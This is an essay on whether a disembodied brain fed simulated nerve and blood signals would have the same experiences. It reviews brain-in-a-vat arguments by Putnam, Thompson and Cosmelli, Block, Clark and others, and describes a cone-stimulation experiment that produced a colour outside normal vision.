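# Could a brain without a body be fed simulated signals and have the same experiences?

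## What the question asks and what a brain receives from its body

Philosophers and neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether a brain needs its body to have the experiences it has. They usually discuss this through a thought experiment called the brain in a vat, in which a scientist removes a brain from its skull, keeps it alive in fluid and connects its nerves to a computer that supplies the impulses a body would have supplied. Gilbert Harman gave the scenario its modern form in 1973, and Hilary Putnam made it famous eight years later. It derives from Descartes's demon, who deceives a mind about everything outside it. Most of the literature is about how anyone could know that they were not such a brain, but the scenario also raises the question of whether the brain would feel what a person feels.

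When someone touches a hot pan, bare nerve endings in the skin of the hand respond, and thin fibres carry impulses up the arm. *Development of interoception* traces one route from such fibres through the spinal cord, the brainstem and the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain) to the insula, a fold of cortex that becomes active when people attend to the state of their bodies. If the body were removed and a device produced the same impulses in the cut ends of the nerves, would it hurt, and would the pain seem to be in the hand? No one has done this to a human brain.

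### Two separate claims

People who answer yes may be relying on one or both of two claims. *Input substitution* is the claim that a brain has the same experience if artificial signals replace those from its body and senses. *Substrate independence* is the claim that experience depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of.

Input substitution could hold even if substrate independence fails. Suppose pain depends on some chemical property of living neurons. A living brain with electrodes on its nerve stumps could then feel the burn, while a silicon copy receiving the same signals would feel nothing. The reverse is also possible. Suppose pain is an activity of a whole agent that has a hand, pulls it away and protects it afterwards, and that such an agent could be made of any material. A robot with silicon circuits and a synthetic hand could then feel the burn, but a living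 brain with a recording playing into its nerves could not.

That last position has real relatives. Thompson and Cosmelli, in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, argue that any vat good enough to keep a brain working normally would amount to a substitute body, and they define a body by its functional organisation, leaving the material open. (Their hypothesis concerns the biological basis of consciousness, so it lends no direct support to a silicon brain.)

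Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever plays that role. Pain, for a functionalist, is roughly the state that tissue damage causes and that in turn causes wincing, withdrawal and the wish for it to stop. Substrate independence follows fairly directly from this view. Input substitution does not, because a functionalist still has to decide where the role begins and ends. If the role runs from skin to muscle, a brain without either may not be able to feel pain, but if it runs from one set of brain events to another, pain doesn't require skin.

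The answer for a brain without a body depends on whether it is a living brain or a computer model of one. For a living brain, input substitution is enough. For a computer model, substrate independence must also hold, and the arguments about that rely on cases where someone replaces neurons with other parts.

### What goes in and what comes out

A device that replaced the body would have to supply much more than the five senses. Afferent (incoming) signals reach the brain through twelve pairs of cranial nerves, which connect to it directly, and through the spinal nerves. Roughly, the cranial nerves serve the eyes, ears, nose, tongue and face, while the spinal nerves carry signals about touch, temperature, pain and limb position from the neck down.

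The brain also senses the body's internal state, which is called interoception. Charles Sherrington introduced the word "interoceptive" in 1906. *Immunoception* lists internal receptors that respond to stretch and pressure, dissolved chemicals, salt concentration and glucose. Most organs have two nerve routes to the brain, according to *Peptide and Lipid Modulation of Glutamatergic Afferent Synaptic Transmission*. One runs mostly through the ninth and tenth cranial nerves to the brainstem, and the other runs through the spinal cord. The tenth is the vagus, which branches to the heart, lungs, stomach and gut. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* (Singer and Damasio, 2025) reports that 80% of the vagus's fibres are afferent, meaning they carry signals towards the brain. *Human organ donor-derived vagus nerve biopsies allow for well-preserved ultrastructure*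 reports an average of about 112,000 fibres in the vagus at the neck, from seven samples. Together, these figures suggest roughly 90,000 inbound fibres in each vagus nerve.

More than four-fifths of the fibres in those samples lacked myelin, the fatty insulation around faster nerve fibres. Singer and Damasio attach great weight to this because chemicals in the surrounding tissue can reach a bare fibre and shift its voltage by amounts too small to trigger an impulse but large enough to alter its later signals. If they are right, a device that reproduced the timing of every impulse in the vagus would still leave out part of what the nerve delivers. The evidence is still thin. They acknowledge that few studies have characterised the molecules involved, and that the electrical cross-talk they also propose between neighbouring fibres has not yet been confirmed in these nerves.

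Some of what reaches the brain from the body travels in the blood rather than along nerves. *Neurophysiological dynamics of visceral signals in emotion, self and bodily consciousness* (Camara, Filippetti and Sel, 2025) describes hormones, such as ghrelin from the stomach, and immune signals of infection and inflammation that arrive this way. Glucose does too. Tightly sealed vessels, known as the blood–brain barrier, shield most of the brain from what the blood carries, but a few small regions lack the seal. One of them, the area postrema, detects toxins and may set off vomiting. Another, the subfornical organ, detects salt levels and signals the hypothalamus, which regulates the kidneys.

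The brain's outgoing (efferent) signals include hormones that it releases into the blood and commands to the muscles, heart, gut and glands.

The neurons in the brain and those linking it to the body have been fully counted in one adult animal, a female fruit fly. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, reconstructed the fly's brain from electron-microscope images. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system (here, the brain) and the connections between them.

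| Neurons entering or leaving the fly brain | Direction | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Photoreceptors of the compound eyes | in | 11,118 |
| Other sensory neurons (smell, taste, touch and so on) | in | 5,375 |
| Neurons ascending from the nerve cord | in | 2,362 |
| Photoreceptors of the smaller eyes | in | 281 |
| Neurons descending to the nerve cord | out | 1,303 |
| Motor neurons of the head | out | 106 |
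| Hormone-releasing neurons | out | 80 |

About 19,000 cells bring signals into the fly's brain and about 1,500 carry them out. The other 118,501 of its 139,255 neurons have all their connections inside the brain. The count covers only cells, so it omits anything that reaches the brain through the fly's body fluids. No one has a comparable inventory for a human.

### Where an artificial signal can enter

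An experimenter can insert a signal at the receptor, along the nerve, or inside the brain. In the hand, for example, the chilli compound capsaicin excites heat-sensitive nerve endings without burning the skin. The experimenter could instead place electrodes around a nerve in the forearm, or an electrode in the thalamus or cortex.

The later a signal is inserted into the normal pathway, the more of that pathway's processing the device has to do. When a film is shown on a screen, the eye still processes the image. A device that stimulates the optic nerve bypasses the retina, so it has to do the retina's processing itself. The response of each nerve fibre depends on the light falling on neighbouring patches of the retina, and Thompson and Cosmelli point out that a device would have to reproduce all those relations, fibre by fibre. Similarly, a pain signal inserted at the thalamus skips the spinal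 cord, where other signals can strengthen or weaken pain signals on their way up.

A brain without a body has no skin or eyes to stimulate, so simulated sensory signals would have to be delivered to the cut nerves or the brain itself. Many blood-borne signals would not need electrodes, because their receptors lie inside the brain and a fluid containing the actual hormone would act on them as usual.

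A success in such experiments is more conclusive than a failure. If a person feels something when a current reaches the cortex, everything upstream of the cortex was unnecessary on that occasion. If they feel nothing, or something odd, the body may matter, or the electrode may have been too crude.

### Open and closed loops

In a closed loop, the brain's outputs change the inputs it receives next, while in an open loop the inputs are the same whatever the brain does. Ordinary life is almost always a closed loop. For example, when the brain moves the eyes, the signals it receives from them change.

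People make about three rapid eye movements a second, and each one sweeps the whole image across the retina. As *Visual Stability and the Motion Aftereffect* notes, this is indistinguishable at the retina from the entire scene moving, yet the room looks still. The standard explanation is that a copy of the motor command goes to the sensory parts of the brain and cancels the change the movement will cause. Physiologists call sensory change caused by one's own movement reafference, and change caused by the world exafference.

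Fukutomi and Carlson (2020), in *A History of Corollary Discharge*, describe the experiment behind the idea. In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt rotated a blowfly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed the direction in which the scene flowed across its eyes. Once the fly began to move, it circled without stopping. When a normal fly turns left, the scene flows right, and a copy of the motor command cancels that flow. In the altered fly the scene flowed left, so the copy added to the flow, and the reflex that normally steadies the fly's gaze kept it turning. If the brain had only switched the reflex off during movement, the fly would have walked normally. Roger Sperry independently produced the same circling in swellfish by rotating one eye. The circling stopped when he removed the part of the midbrain that received signals from that eye, but this also removed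 the input, so the result alone does not show where the brain compares the copy with the signals from the eye.

*Perisaccadic and Attentional Remapping of Receptive Fields* recounts a case in which the brain commanded an eye movement but the image did not shift. The physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz examined a man with a paralysed eye muscle who saw the world move and then drift back when he tried to look towards the paralysed side. A brain without a body would constantly face a similar mismatch if its optic nerves carried a recording. The picture would shift at moments unrelated to its eye commands, and the scene would probably lurch several times a second. For the brain to see a still room, the device would have to read every outgoing command and move the image to match.

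The burned hand has a loop too, since pulling away from the pan changes what the nerves carry. The organs also have loops. For example, the brain changes the heart rate, which changes the signals the heart sends back. The stomach is a partial exception. Camara and colleagues note that its basic rhythm of about three cycles a minute continues even after disconnection from the central nervous system. An open-loop device might therefore imitate it fairly well, at least until the brain was under stress.

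### What would count as the same experience

Two experiences can match in what they are like, in what they are about, or in what the person would report. What an experience is like is called its phenomenal character, and what it is about is its content. The idea of phenomenal character owes much to Thomas Nagel, who held that a creature has conscious states if there is "something that it is like" to be that creature. If a burned left hand throbs, the throbbing is phenomenal character, and the content is that the hand is damaged. A brain without a body could feel exactly the same throbbing but be wrong about the damage, because it has no left hand.

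In *Concepts of Consciousness*, Ned Block distinguishes phenomenal character from both content and function, though he grants that a difference in one often brings a difference in the other. According to Thompson and Cosmelli, he thinks that a brain without a body, formed by a chance fluctuation of particles and in the right state, would have an experience with the same phenomenal character as an embodied person's but not the same content. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, dispute the separation of phenomenal character from function. They argue that the thought experiments behind it ask people to imagine a completed science, and so mostly reflect what we don't yet know.

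An experimenter has only reports to go on, and they are imperfect. People can be mistaken about their own conscious states, and a brain without a body cannot speak, so someone would have to decode its outgoing signals. The problem is worse with a computer model. A model that reproduced every causal step from input to output would output "my hand hurts" whether or not it felt anything, because an accurate model produces the same output as the brain.

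Putnam's argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) concerns what a brain's thoughts are about. He imagines a universe containing only brains, a vat and the computers that stimulate them. This arrangement arose by chance, and the brains have always been in the vat. Putnam compares them to a Martian who has never had any contact with trees and who forms a tree-like mental picture from an accidental blob of paint. Putnam holds that the Martian's picture does not represent a tree, because no causal chain connects it to one, and that the same applies to a vat brain's thought "there is a tree". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* considers Putnam's three candidates for what the brain's word "tree" refers to: something in its own stream of experiences, the electrical impulses, or the features of the program that cause the impulses. It prefers the program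 features, because they play the same role in the brain's use of the word that trees play in ours. On that reading, the brain's thought would be true, but it would be about the program.

This leads to a short argument against the sceptic. If I am such a brain, my word "tree" does not refer to trees. But it does refer to trees, so I am not such a brain. Critics reply that nobody could know that their word "tree" refers to trees without already knowing that they were outside the vat. The argument also applies only to brains that have always been in a vat. An English speaker who had only recently been put in one would still mean trees by "tree".

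None of this settles whether the brain feels anything. Putnam identifies the relevant program features as those that cause experiences just like a person's when looking at a tree, so he assumes that the experiences match in phenomenal character and asks what else would differ. The lifelong brain's word "hand" might refer to a piece of software, but if the burn hurts, the pain that its word "pain" refers to is presumably there in the vat.

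### Being conscious at all

Creature consciousness is being conscious at all, as distinct from having a particular experience. (Rosenthal and Weisberg use the term differently, to mean being awake and responsive, and allow that a creature could be both while none of its mental states was conscious.) To study particular experiences, researchers might show a face to one eye and a house to the other, and record what changes in the brain as the volunteer reports switching from seeing one to seeing the other. To study creature consciousness, they compare waking with anaesthesia or coma.

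The neural correlate of an experience is the smallest set of brain events sufficient for it. Thompson and Cosmelli object that in every face-and-house experiment the volunteer is already conscious, so the brain events that go with seeing the face are sufficient only in someone who is already conscious. Stimulating the brain of an awake patient has the same limitation. It can show that a current produces a feeling in a conscious person, but not whether a brain without a body would be conscious at all.

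Singer and Damasio think the background comes from the body. On their account, consciousness is founded on feelings such as hunger, thirst and well-being, which arise from continuous sensing of the body's interior. A device that supplied only the signals from a burned hand, and nothing from the gut, heart or blood, might therefore produce no pain. Someone who holds the brainbound view, that brain events alone fix experience and the body matters only by influencing them, can accept all the physiology and still disagree, because the structures that receive those signals are in the brain and need only the signals, whether or not a gut sends them.

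## The brain in a vat and what it would have to supply

If the brainbound view is right, a brain in a vat will feel the burned hand as long as it receives the right signals. Most philosophers who tell the story have a supercomputer supply the signals and don't examine what that would take. Thompson and Cosmelli followed the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who opened *Consciousness Explained* (1991) by treating the vat as an engineering problem. They worked out what the vat would have to do for the brain to function exactly as it does in a body. They wanted to defend the enactive view, that experience is an activity of a whole living body engaged with its surroundings.

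### Keeping the tissue alive

The brain floats in a fluid that carries away its waste, so the vat needs a similar fluid and a way to renew it. The vat must also supply blood or a substitute. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of the energy the body gets from oxygen, and even a brief drop in blood supply, as can happen when someone stands up too fast, can impair thinking.

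The blood supply would have to vary across the brain and over time, because when the neurons in one patch become more active, blood flow to that patch rises to match. Physiologists call this functional hyperaemia. *Embodiment or Envatment?* (Cosmelli and Thompson 2010), an earlier version of the argument, lists some of the signals involved. Active neurons release potassium, lactate, nitric oxide and other substances that act on nearby vessels, and support cells called astrocytes release more. Artificial vessels would have to respond to all of these, spot by spot. The builders would do better to keep the brain's own vessels and attach a pump to the ends, which both versions of the argument allow.

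The pump and its fluid would still have to respond to the brain. When the brain needs more glucose, for example, it signals the adrenal glands to release cortisol and adrenaline. The pancreas then releases less insulin, muscle and fat take up less glucose, and the level in the blood rises. Cortisol also acts on receptors in the brain, which is how the brain regulates this process. A vat has no adrenal glands or pancreas, so a machine would have to detect the brain's outgoing signals, raise the glucose and add the cortisol.

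The builders also couldn't plan the supply in advance from the scenes they meant to show the brain, because most of the brain's activity isn't a response to those scenes. Cosmelli and Thompson cite an estimate by the neurologist Marcus Raichle that the brain uses no more than 1% of its energy to deal with the environment. The rest goes to activity that the brain generates itself, and the vat would have to keep up with that activity from moment to moment.

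Thompson and Cosmelli conclude from this that the brain and its support system must regulate each other, which follows. They also conclude that the support system needs a robustness and flexibility found only in organisms, which goes beyond what the physiology shows. A pump that measures oxygen and acidity and adjusts itself is a feedback controller, and engineers build those routinely. Experimenters have kept isolated animal brains going for hours with fairly crude equipment, although it is unclear how much those brains were doing.

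### Why a recording fails

Suppose the tissue is alive. The builders now have to supply the signals, and a recording of someone else's would be the simplest source. A little notation shows where it goes wrong. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at moment t, and let u(t) be everything that reaches it from outside at that moment, by nerve or by blood. Then

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

where f stands for whatever the brain's physiology does in one step. The brain also sends signals out, y(t) = g(x(t)), and in an embodied person these affect the next input:

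u(t+1) = h(y(t), w(t))

where w(t) is the state of the body and its surroundings. A recording replaces this last equation with a fixed list of inputs.

Suppose the list was recorded from someone who looked at a window at the fifth step, so its sixth entry is a view of the window. If the brain in the vat sends a command to look at a cup instead, the sixth input should be a view of the cup, but the recording still supplies the window. Every later entry also comes from a series of actions that this brain didn't take.

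The recording fails only if the brain does something different, though. Suppose that the brain in the vat starts in exactly the state that the recorded person's brain was in, and that f involves no randomness. Then x(1) is the same for both brains, and since the next input is also the same, so is x(2), and so on for as long as the recording lasts. The command at the fifth step is to look at the window, and a view of the window duly arrives. In that special case, cutting the loop makes no difference to any brain state. (Arnold Zuboff built a well-known story on replays of this kind.)

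No real brain would meet those conditions. Thompson and Cosmelli describe the brain as a system in which tiny initial differences grow very large. They give no rate, but if a difference of one part in a million doubled every tenth of a second, it would be as large as the brain's state itself after two seconds. Heat alone makes molecules move at random, so no two brains could start out or stay exactly alike.

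### Counting the branches

The builders might try preparing a recording for everything the brain could do. According to Thompson and Cosmelli, Dennett ruled this out because the possibilities multiply too fast to store. If the eyes move three times a second, each time to one of ten targets, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible sequences in the first second, and each further second multiplies that number by 1,000.

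| Time elapsed | Possible sequences of eye movements | Views needed for the sequence actually taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,000 | 3 |
| 10 seconds | 10³⁰ | 30 |
| 27 seconds | 10⁸¹ | 81 |
| 1 minute | 10¹⁸⁰ | 180 |

Physicists estimate that the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the library would outgrow it in under half a minute.

This overstates the case for eye movements alone, because looking at things doesn't usually change them. If the room is still, the view of the cup is the same whichever targets came before it, so ten stored views are enough. If the room changes by itself, as with a television on, the library needs ten views for each of the three glances a second, or 1,800 a minute. The retina adapts, so its signals also depend on the last few views, which makes the library bigger but not explosively so. The library does grow explosively when the brain's choices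 alter what happens next. If it can pick up the cup, drop it, or talk to someone who replies, each choice opens a different future, and the numbers in the table apply to those choices.

A simulator doesn't need to store these futures because it can wait for the brain's command and compute only the branch taken. The work therefore grows in proportion to time, as the right-hand column shows. Video games similarly draw each view as the player turns, so their designers don't have to draw every possible path in advance.

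In 1991 Dennett thought that computing the right signals as they were needed would also be beyond the fastest computer. Computers can now do this for images on a screen, but a vat would have to produce the impulses in every sensory nerve fibre, for touch, balance and the gut as well as sight. That is still very hard, but the difficulty now lies in modelling an eye, a hand or a stomach accurately enough and running the model fast enough, rather than in a combinatorial explosion.

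The simulation would have to supply signals to a little over four million nerve fibres, leaving out those for smell, taste, balance and the face. Anatomy textbooks put each optic nerve at about a million fibres and each auditory nerve at about 30,000. The sensory roots of the spinal nerves hold very roughly a million on each side, though counts vary, and each vagus nerve has about 90,000 inbound fibres. If a device decided a thousand times a second whether each fibre should fire, it would have to send about four billion yes-or-no signals a second, or half a gigabyte. An ordinary computer drive can handle that rate, but connecting a separate contact to each fibre, most of them far thinner than a hair, is well beyond any surgeon.

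Thompson and Cosmelli think the best and probably the only solution is to stop trying to compute the signals and instead give the brain real synthetic sense organs and muscles that it can control. Part of their support comes from work on feeding in the sea slug *Aplysia*, which Cosmelli and Thompson describe in more detail. The slug's muscles respond slowly, in a way that depends on their recent activity, and good feeding movements come from nerves and muscles acting on each other. This is a good reason to include the properties of muscle in a simulated body, but it doesn't show that a simulated muscle would be worse than a synthetic one, since the nerve endings would receive the same impulses from either.

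### A body by another name

By this stage the vat regulates its supplies in step with the brain, and the brain controls a set of sense organs and muscles. Thompson and Cosmelli therefore call an adequate vat a surrogate body, meaning a self-sustaining system that controls its own interactions with the outside world. They offer this as a null hypothesis, an assumption that stands until someone shows it is wrong.

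This question mixes three kinds of claim: what anyone could build, whether scientists could explain consciousness by studying the brain alone, and what experience consists in. The argument so far concerns what anyone could build, and it weakens input substitution less than one might expect. Suppose a brain connected to pumps, processors and artificial nerve endings felt the burn exactly as a person does. Thompson and Cosmelli would say that the brain had a body. But the signals would still be artificial and the experience would be the same, which is all that input substitution claims.

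Antonio Damasio had made a similar point in *Descartes' Error* (1994), a book about the body's role in emotion and reasoning. He imagined someone mimicking the body's signals at the dangling nerves of a brain without a body, and suspected that the brain would have "some mind". But he argued that the experimenter would have built a substitute for the body, and so confirmed that a normal mind needs the kind of input a body provides. He also doubted that the simulated signals could match the body states that a brain triggers when it is evaluating something.

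The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro thought this was confused. In *The Mind Incarnate* (2004), he asked why, if the experimenter can mimic the inputs precisely, the brain would have only some mind and not a normal one. If the experimenter cannot, he argued, Damasio has refused to accept the premise of the thought experiment.

Thompson and Cosmelli defend Damasio by arguing that identical inputs don't guarantee identical states. In the notation above, the next state x(t+1) depends on the current state x(t) as well as the input u(t), and small differences in x(t) grow. They add that most inputs result from the brain's own unpredictable activity, so matching them in advance is probably impossible in a universe with any randomness.

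Small differences would indeed grow, but that doesn't help Damasio much, because the same would happen to two brains in ordinary bodies. If someone copied a person, body included, and put the copies in identical rooms, they would soon be thinking different things, and nobody would conclude that one of them lacked a normal mind. The vat brain needs inputs that fit its own actions, not the inputs that some other brain received. A simulator in a closed loop would supply fitting inputs, which brings back Shapiro's question of why the brain would have anything less than a normal mind if those inputs were as good as a body's. Damasio's doubt is best read as a prediction that they wouldn't be as good, which is a claim about feasibility. Thompson and Cosmelli themselves say it is an open question whether a brain with less than perfect input would be conscious.

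### Does the brain need a past?

A brain in a vat might have different experiences because it has had a different life. This matters a great deal on Noë's view. In *Précis of Action in Perception* (2006), he holds that perceiving is a way of acting, like a blind person finding their way through a cluttered room by tapping. Elsewhere he concludes from this that an exact copy of his brain, existing only for an instant, would have no experience, because experience takes time and involves surroundings.

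Clark (2009), in *Spreading the Joy?*, replies that this makes less difference than it seems. Suppose a freak accident produces a copy of someone's brain. If experience needs a certain series of brain states over, say, half a second, the accident could produce the whole series. The copy would then go through the same states as the original, but with no past and no body. On Clark's view, an experience may need to last a while, but it needs no history before that. Even Cosmelli and Thompson don't dispute that history is irrelevant to whether something is conscious at all, and they observe that almost all philosophers think so.

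A brain's history does shape it, however. When young animals sleep, their muscles twitch, and feedback from the twitches helps to organise spinal reflexes and the cortex's map of the body. The way a ferret's auditory cortex codes the direction of sounds also changes as the animal grows. Researchers used sound processing to let infant ferrets hear as if through adult ears, and found that these changes seemed to come entirely from the growth of the ears. Cosmelli and Thompson take this as evidence of how much the body contributes. In the same experiment, though, a simulated body part had the same effect as a real one, at least on the cells studied in the auditory cortex.

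So the answer depends on when the brain went into the vat. An adult's brain already has the organisation it developed during a childhood with a body. A brain that had always been in a vat would also need the twitches and the growing ears, or something equivalent. Neither brain would need a past identical to anyone else's. People with quite different childhoods all feel pain when they touch a hot pan, presumably in much the same way, although nobody can check how closely their pains match.

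### Unplugging the brain from the body

The philosopher Susan Hurley examined the reasoning that makes the vat seem possible. Such a thought experiment holds everything inside a boundary (here, the brain) constant and varies everything outside it. This works only if the inside can be moved from one set of surroundings to another without changing. Thompson and Cosmelli argue that the brain can't be, because any change in neural activity upsets the balance of the blood and tissue, forcing an adjustment that in turn affects the neurons.

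Hurley saw that this doesn't refute the brainbound view. It could still be true that any two people in the same brain state would have the same experience, even if no one could ever put a brain in that state without a body. Philosophers call this the supervenience of experience on the brain. Thompson and Cosmelli accept that it may hold. They conclude only that explanations of consciousness must include the whole organism, which leaves open what experience consists in.

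Even for explanation, the fact that a brain can't be unplugged from its body is a doubtful reason to think it can't be explained separately. The cells that set the heart's rhythm die without blood from the lungs, yet physiologists explain the rhythm by what happens in those cells and treat the lungs as a necessary condition. Cosmelli and Thompson reply that when everything in a system affects everything else, it may be that no part is responsible on its own. Cosmelli and Thompson have a point if the brain and body are that entangled, but the degree of entanglement has to be measured, and they mostly infer it from examples.

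Gallagher (2024), in *Phenomenology and interoception*, argues that a vat leaves out hormones, neurotransmitter chemistry, and the processing the body does before a signal reaches a nerve and after a command leaves one. He adds that the brain would start to rewire itself as soon as the body was gone. In his view, the thought experiment "reverses itself" and shows that human experience needs a human body. He argues that anyone who calls these difficulties merely practical has to show that rewiring and evolution don't matter in principle.

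His point about rewiring is a serious problem for any crude vat, because rewiring would change the function f, and the same signal would then have a different effect. But brains rewire in response to the activity they receive. If the device supplied the activity that the body used to supply, little would cause the brain to rewire, apart from the injury of the surgery. Evolution explains why the brain requires input of a certain kind, but it doesn't follow that the input has to come from a body.

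### Causes and constituents

The brainbound view needs a distinction that Block drew in a 2005 review of Noë's book *Action in Perception*. He argued that having a body and knowing how to use it cause perceptual experience, but the experience itself consists of a particular pattern of brain activity. If something else caused the same pattern, the experience would still occur. In the case of the hot pan, the skin and the nerves in the arm are causes of the pain, and something in the brain constitutes it. Clark illustrates the distinction with a television. The signal from a transmitter controls the picture from moment to moment, but the transmitter is not part of the equipment in the set that makes the picture.

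Block also distinguishes the core neural correlate of an experience, which makes it different from other experiences, such as seeing a face rather than a house, from the total correlate, which includes everything else in the brain that is needed to have any experience. Cosmelli and Thompson object that the total correlate works only under certain background conditions, which normally include a body, and that nobody has a rule for deciding what is background and what is part of the correlate. Scientists tend to pick out whatever seems most important for what they want to explain.

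Clark thinks the brainbound view is probably true of consciousness, but he rejects the argument that if a brain in a vat has the same experiences when fed the right signals, the body was only a cause of them. He imagines a damaged brain that has lost area MT, the part of the visual cortex that deals with motion. Scientists put it in a vat that does MT's work, and the brain's owner sees things move again. By the same reasoning, MT was never part of the machinery of seeing motion, which is absurd. The replacement could be repeated until a single neuron remained, with the vat doing the work of all the others.

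Clark concludes that the vat is either unfair, because it leaves out something the body provides, or useless as evidence, because it provides everything the body does. He is right about the dispute over what constitutes experience. Even a perfect vat would not settle it, because Block could say that the experience was in the brain, and Noë could say that it was in the brain and the vat together. Whether the brain would feel the same doesn't depend on which of them is right, but how to build the vat does. If Block is right, a device could skip the nerves and produce the right pattern inside the brain by any means available. If Noë is right, the device has to reproduce the brain's active interaction with a world.

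Clark finds one argument for the enactive side promising. Noë suggests that rolling a liquid across the tongue may be the only biologically possible way to produce the exact taste of a wine. The experience might depend on a sequence of brain states that cannot occur unless the body drives it. Clark replies that the body may be too slow to be part of the process that produces experience. Some neuroscientists think that conscious experience requires widely separated groups of neurons to fire together to within about a thousandth of a second, and the heavy body transmits slow changes but damps fast ones. If they are right, signals that pass through muscles and limbs can drive the brain but cannot take part in the fast process itself, so they cause the experience without being part of it.

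Thompson and Cosmelli have several replies to the timing argument. The body is not always the slow part, since light passes through the eye in a fraction of the time the brain takes to respond to it. Fast processes in the brain may also be necessary for seeing without being sufficient. Finally, the argument applies only to particular experiences, which come and go quickly, and not to the slower background of being conscious at all. The last reply is the strongest, because hormones and blood chemistry, the body's most obvious contributions to that background, work slowly.

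The timing argument also depends on how the body happens to be built. Clark grants that a fast enough link between the brain and a machine might extend the physical basis of consciousness beyond the head. Vold makes this her main objection in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, arguing that foreseeable advances in technology will overcome the limits on speed and bandwidth. A vat with four million fast connections would be such an advance. The timing argument rests on a conjecture about synchronised firing as well, and Clark claims only that the conjecture has some plausibility. According to Hanna (2011), in *Minding the Body*, Clark cautiously concludes that the arguments for extending consciousness beyond the nervous system fall short, so the default should stand.

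Hurley's version of the enactive view may be harder for Block to answer than Noë's. She held that perception and intention both depend on how the signals entering the brain relate to those leaving it. Gangopadhyay argues in *Enactivism and the Unity of Perception and Action* that this avoids the charge of mistaking a cause of perception for a constituent of it, because action is not an outside influence on perception if both arise from a single system of feedback. A vat would preserve that system if the brain's output affected its input in a closed loop, but not if the brain were only fed a recording. On this view, the builders would have to supply the loop but might not have to supply a physical body.

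### Nerves, buckets and stomachs

Block and Clark disagree with Noë about whether the physical basis of experience lies entirely in the brain, but the nerves connecting the brain to the body may matter too. Aranyosi (2013), in *Toward a Well-Innervated Philosophy of Mind*, complains that philosophers treat the peripheral nerves, those outside the brain and spinal cord, as mere cables. He thinks they are part of what pain is. To make a brain in a vat feel an oversensitive foot, he argues, a computer would need some counterpart of the damaged fibres, the delay they cause, and the spinal cord's control over pain signals. When the brain tried to roll over in bed, the computer would also have to change which patch of imaginary skin pressed on the sheet. Aranyosi says a computer that did all this would have a peripheral nervous system, not merely simulate one. The brain's outgoing signals would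 be the computer's incoming ones, so each would serve as a body for the other.

He agrees with Thompson and Cosmelli up to this point, but he concludes that a conscious brain in a vat is impossible. He argues that pain involves nerves responding to something harmful, and that the vat contains nothing harmful, only electrical signals responding to one another. This conclusion fits poorly with his own premises. If the computer really has some kind of skin and nerves, it is hard to see why its simulated cat's claws shouldn't count as some kind of harm.

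Aranyosi gives a definite answer to the functionalist's problem of where the causal role of pain begins and ends. It begins with an event outside the nervous system, such as a burn, and ends with one beyond the junction of nerve and muscle, such as a contraction. He says that if surgeons connected one man's pain nerves to another man's brain, the pain would belong to the system made up of both. He also says that if someone attached two human arms with working nerves to a bucket of water, so that the hands pulled away from harm, the bucket and nerves together would be in pain. Most people will take that as a reason to doubt the account. Phantom limb pain is a more practical difficulty for it, and the philosopher Jesse Prinz cites such pain as evidence that the correlates of experience are inside the skull.

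Block's strongest case is a brain that forms by chance and happens to be in the right state, with no nerves, vat or computer. Thompson and Cosmelli ask what this brain is made of. If it is only neurons, without the support cells, vessels and immune cells that normally surround them, it would fall apart before it could experience anything. If it includes those, one may ask why the list stops there. They also argue that even a free-standing brain that held together would have no experience, just as a stomach outside the body that went through the same internal states as one inside it would not be digesting anything.

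The comparison is less damaging to a brain in a vat than to one that forms by chance. A stomach outside the body does digest if someone puts food in it and keeps it working, and a vat with a closed loop would supply the brain with something like food. The comparison also assumes, as Thompson and Cosmelli think, that feeling a burn is like digesting, which can't happen without food. Block thinks that it is more like secreting acid, which an empty stomach can do with only a trigger.

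## Touch, hearing and colour produced by artificial signals

Nobody can yet supply all the signals a brain without a body would need, but researchers and surgeons already supply a small part of them to people whose brains are intact. They aim light at single cells in the eye, or put electrodes beside the auditory nerve or in the cortex. The recipients can describe what they experience, and some can compare it with the natural version, so their reports show how closely experience follows a signal from an artificial source.

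### A colour outside normal vision

The human retina has three kinds of colour-sensitive cell, the L, M and S cones, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. A single cone can't distinguish a dim light at the wavelength it responds to best from a bright light at another, so neurons further along must compare cones of different kinds, as *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision* explains. Every wavelength that excites M cones also excites L cones, S cones or both, so in normal life the brain never receives a signal from M cones alone.

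Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, tried to produce colour sensations by stimulating individual cones in the retina. To use their system, called Oz, they first identified the type of each of 1,000 to 2,000 cones in a small patch of each volunteer's retina. The volunteer then stared at a fixed point while infrared imaging tracked the tiny movements of the retina and a laser fired about 100,000 doses of light a second, each aimed at a particular cone. The laser had a single wavelength that ordinarily looks green, but volunteers saw orange, yellow, green or blue-green when the researchers varied only which cones it hit and how strongly.

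In the main test, the Oz patch alternated with a second patch, and the volunteer turned dials until the two colours looked the same. Five people made 222 matches. When the system aimed only at M cones, none of them could find a match without first diluting the Oz patch with white light, even among single-wavelength lights, which are the most saturated colours the eye normally sees. If *o* is the Oz colour, *w* the added white and *t* the single-wavelength light, then *o* + *w* = *t*, so *o* = *t* − *w*. No lamp can emit a negative amount of white, so no mixture of real lights has the colour *o*. The researchers named it "olo".

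The signal the volunteers received was far from purely M. The best fit to their matches implied that only a third of the light caught by cones went to the intended cone, and the rest leaked to its neighbours. If a third of the cones are M cones, each M cone gets about two and a half times as much light as each of the others, which was evidently enough to push the colour past the normal limit.

Three of the five volunteers were co-authors of the paper, but the result doesn't rest only on their descriptions. The researchers mixed in trials in which each dose landed two cones away from its target, without telling the volunteers which trials were which. In those trials the patch looked the ordinary colour of the laser. The volunteers could also see a red line on an olo background, and tell which way it was tilted, only when the doses hit the right cones. A smaller reservation is that the patch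 was uneven. The volunteers were told to match whichever part looked least like the laser, so their matches describe the part where the effect was strongest.

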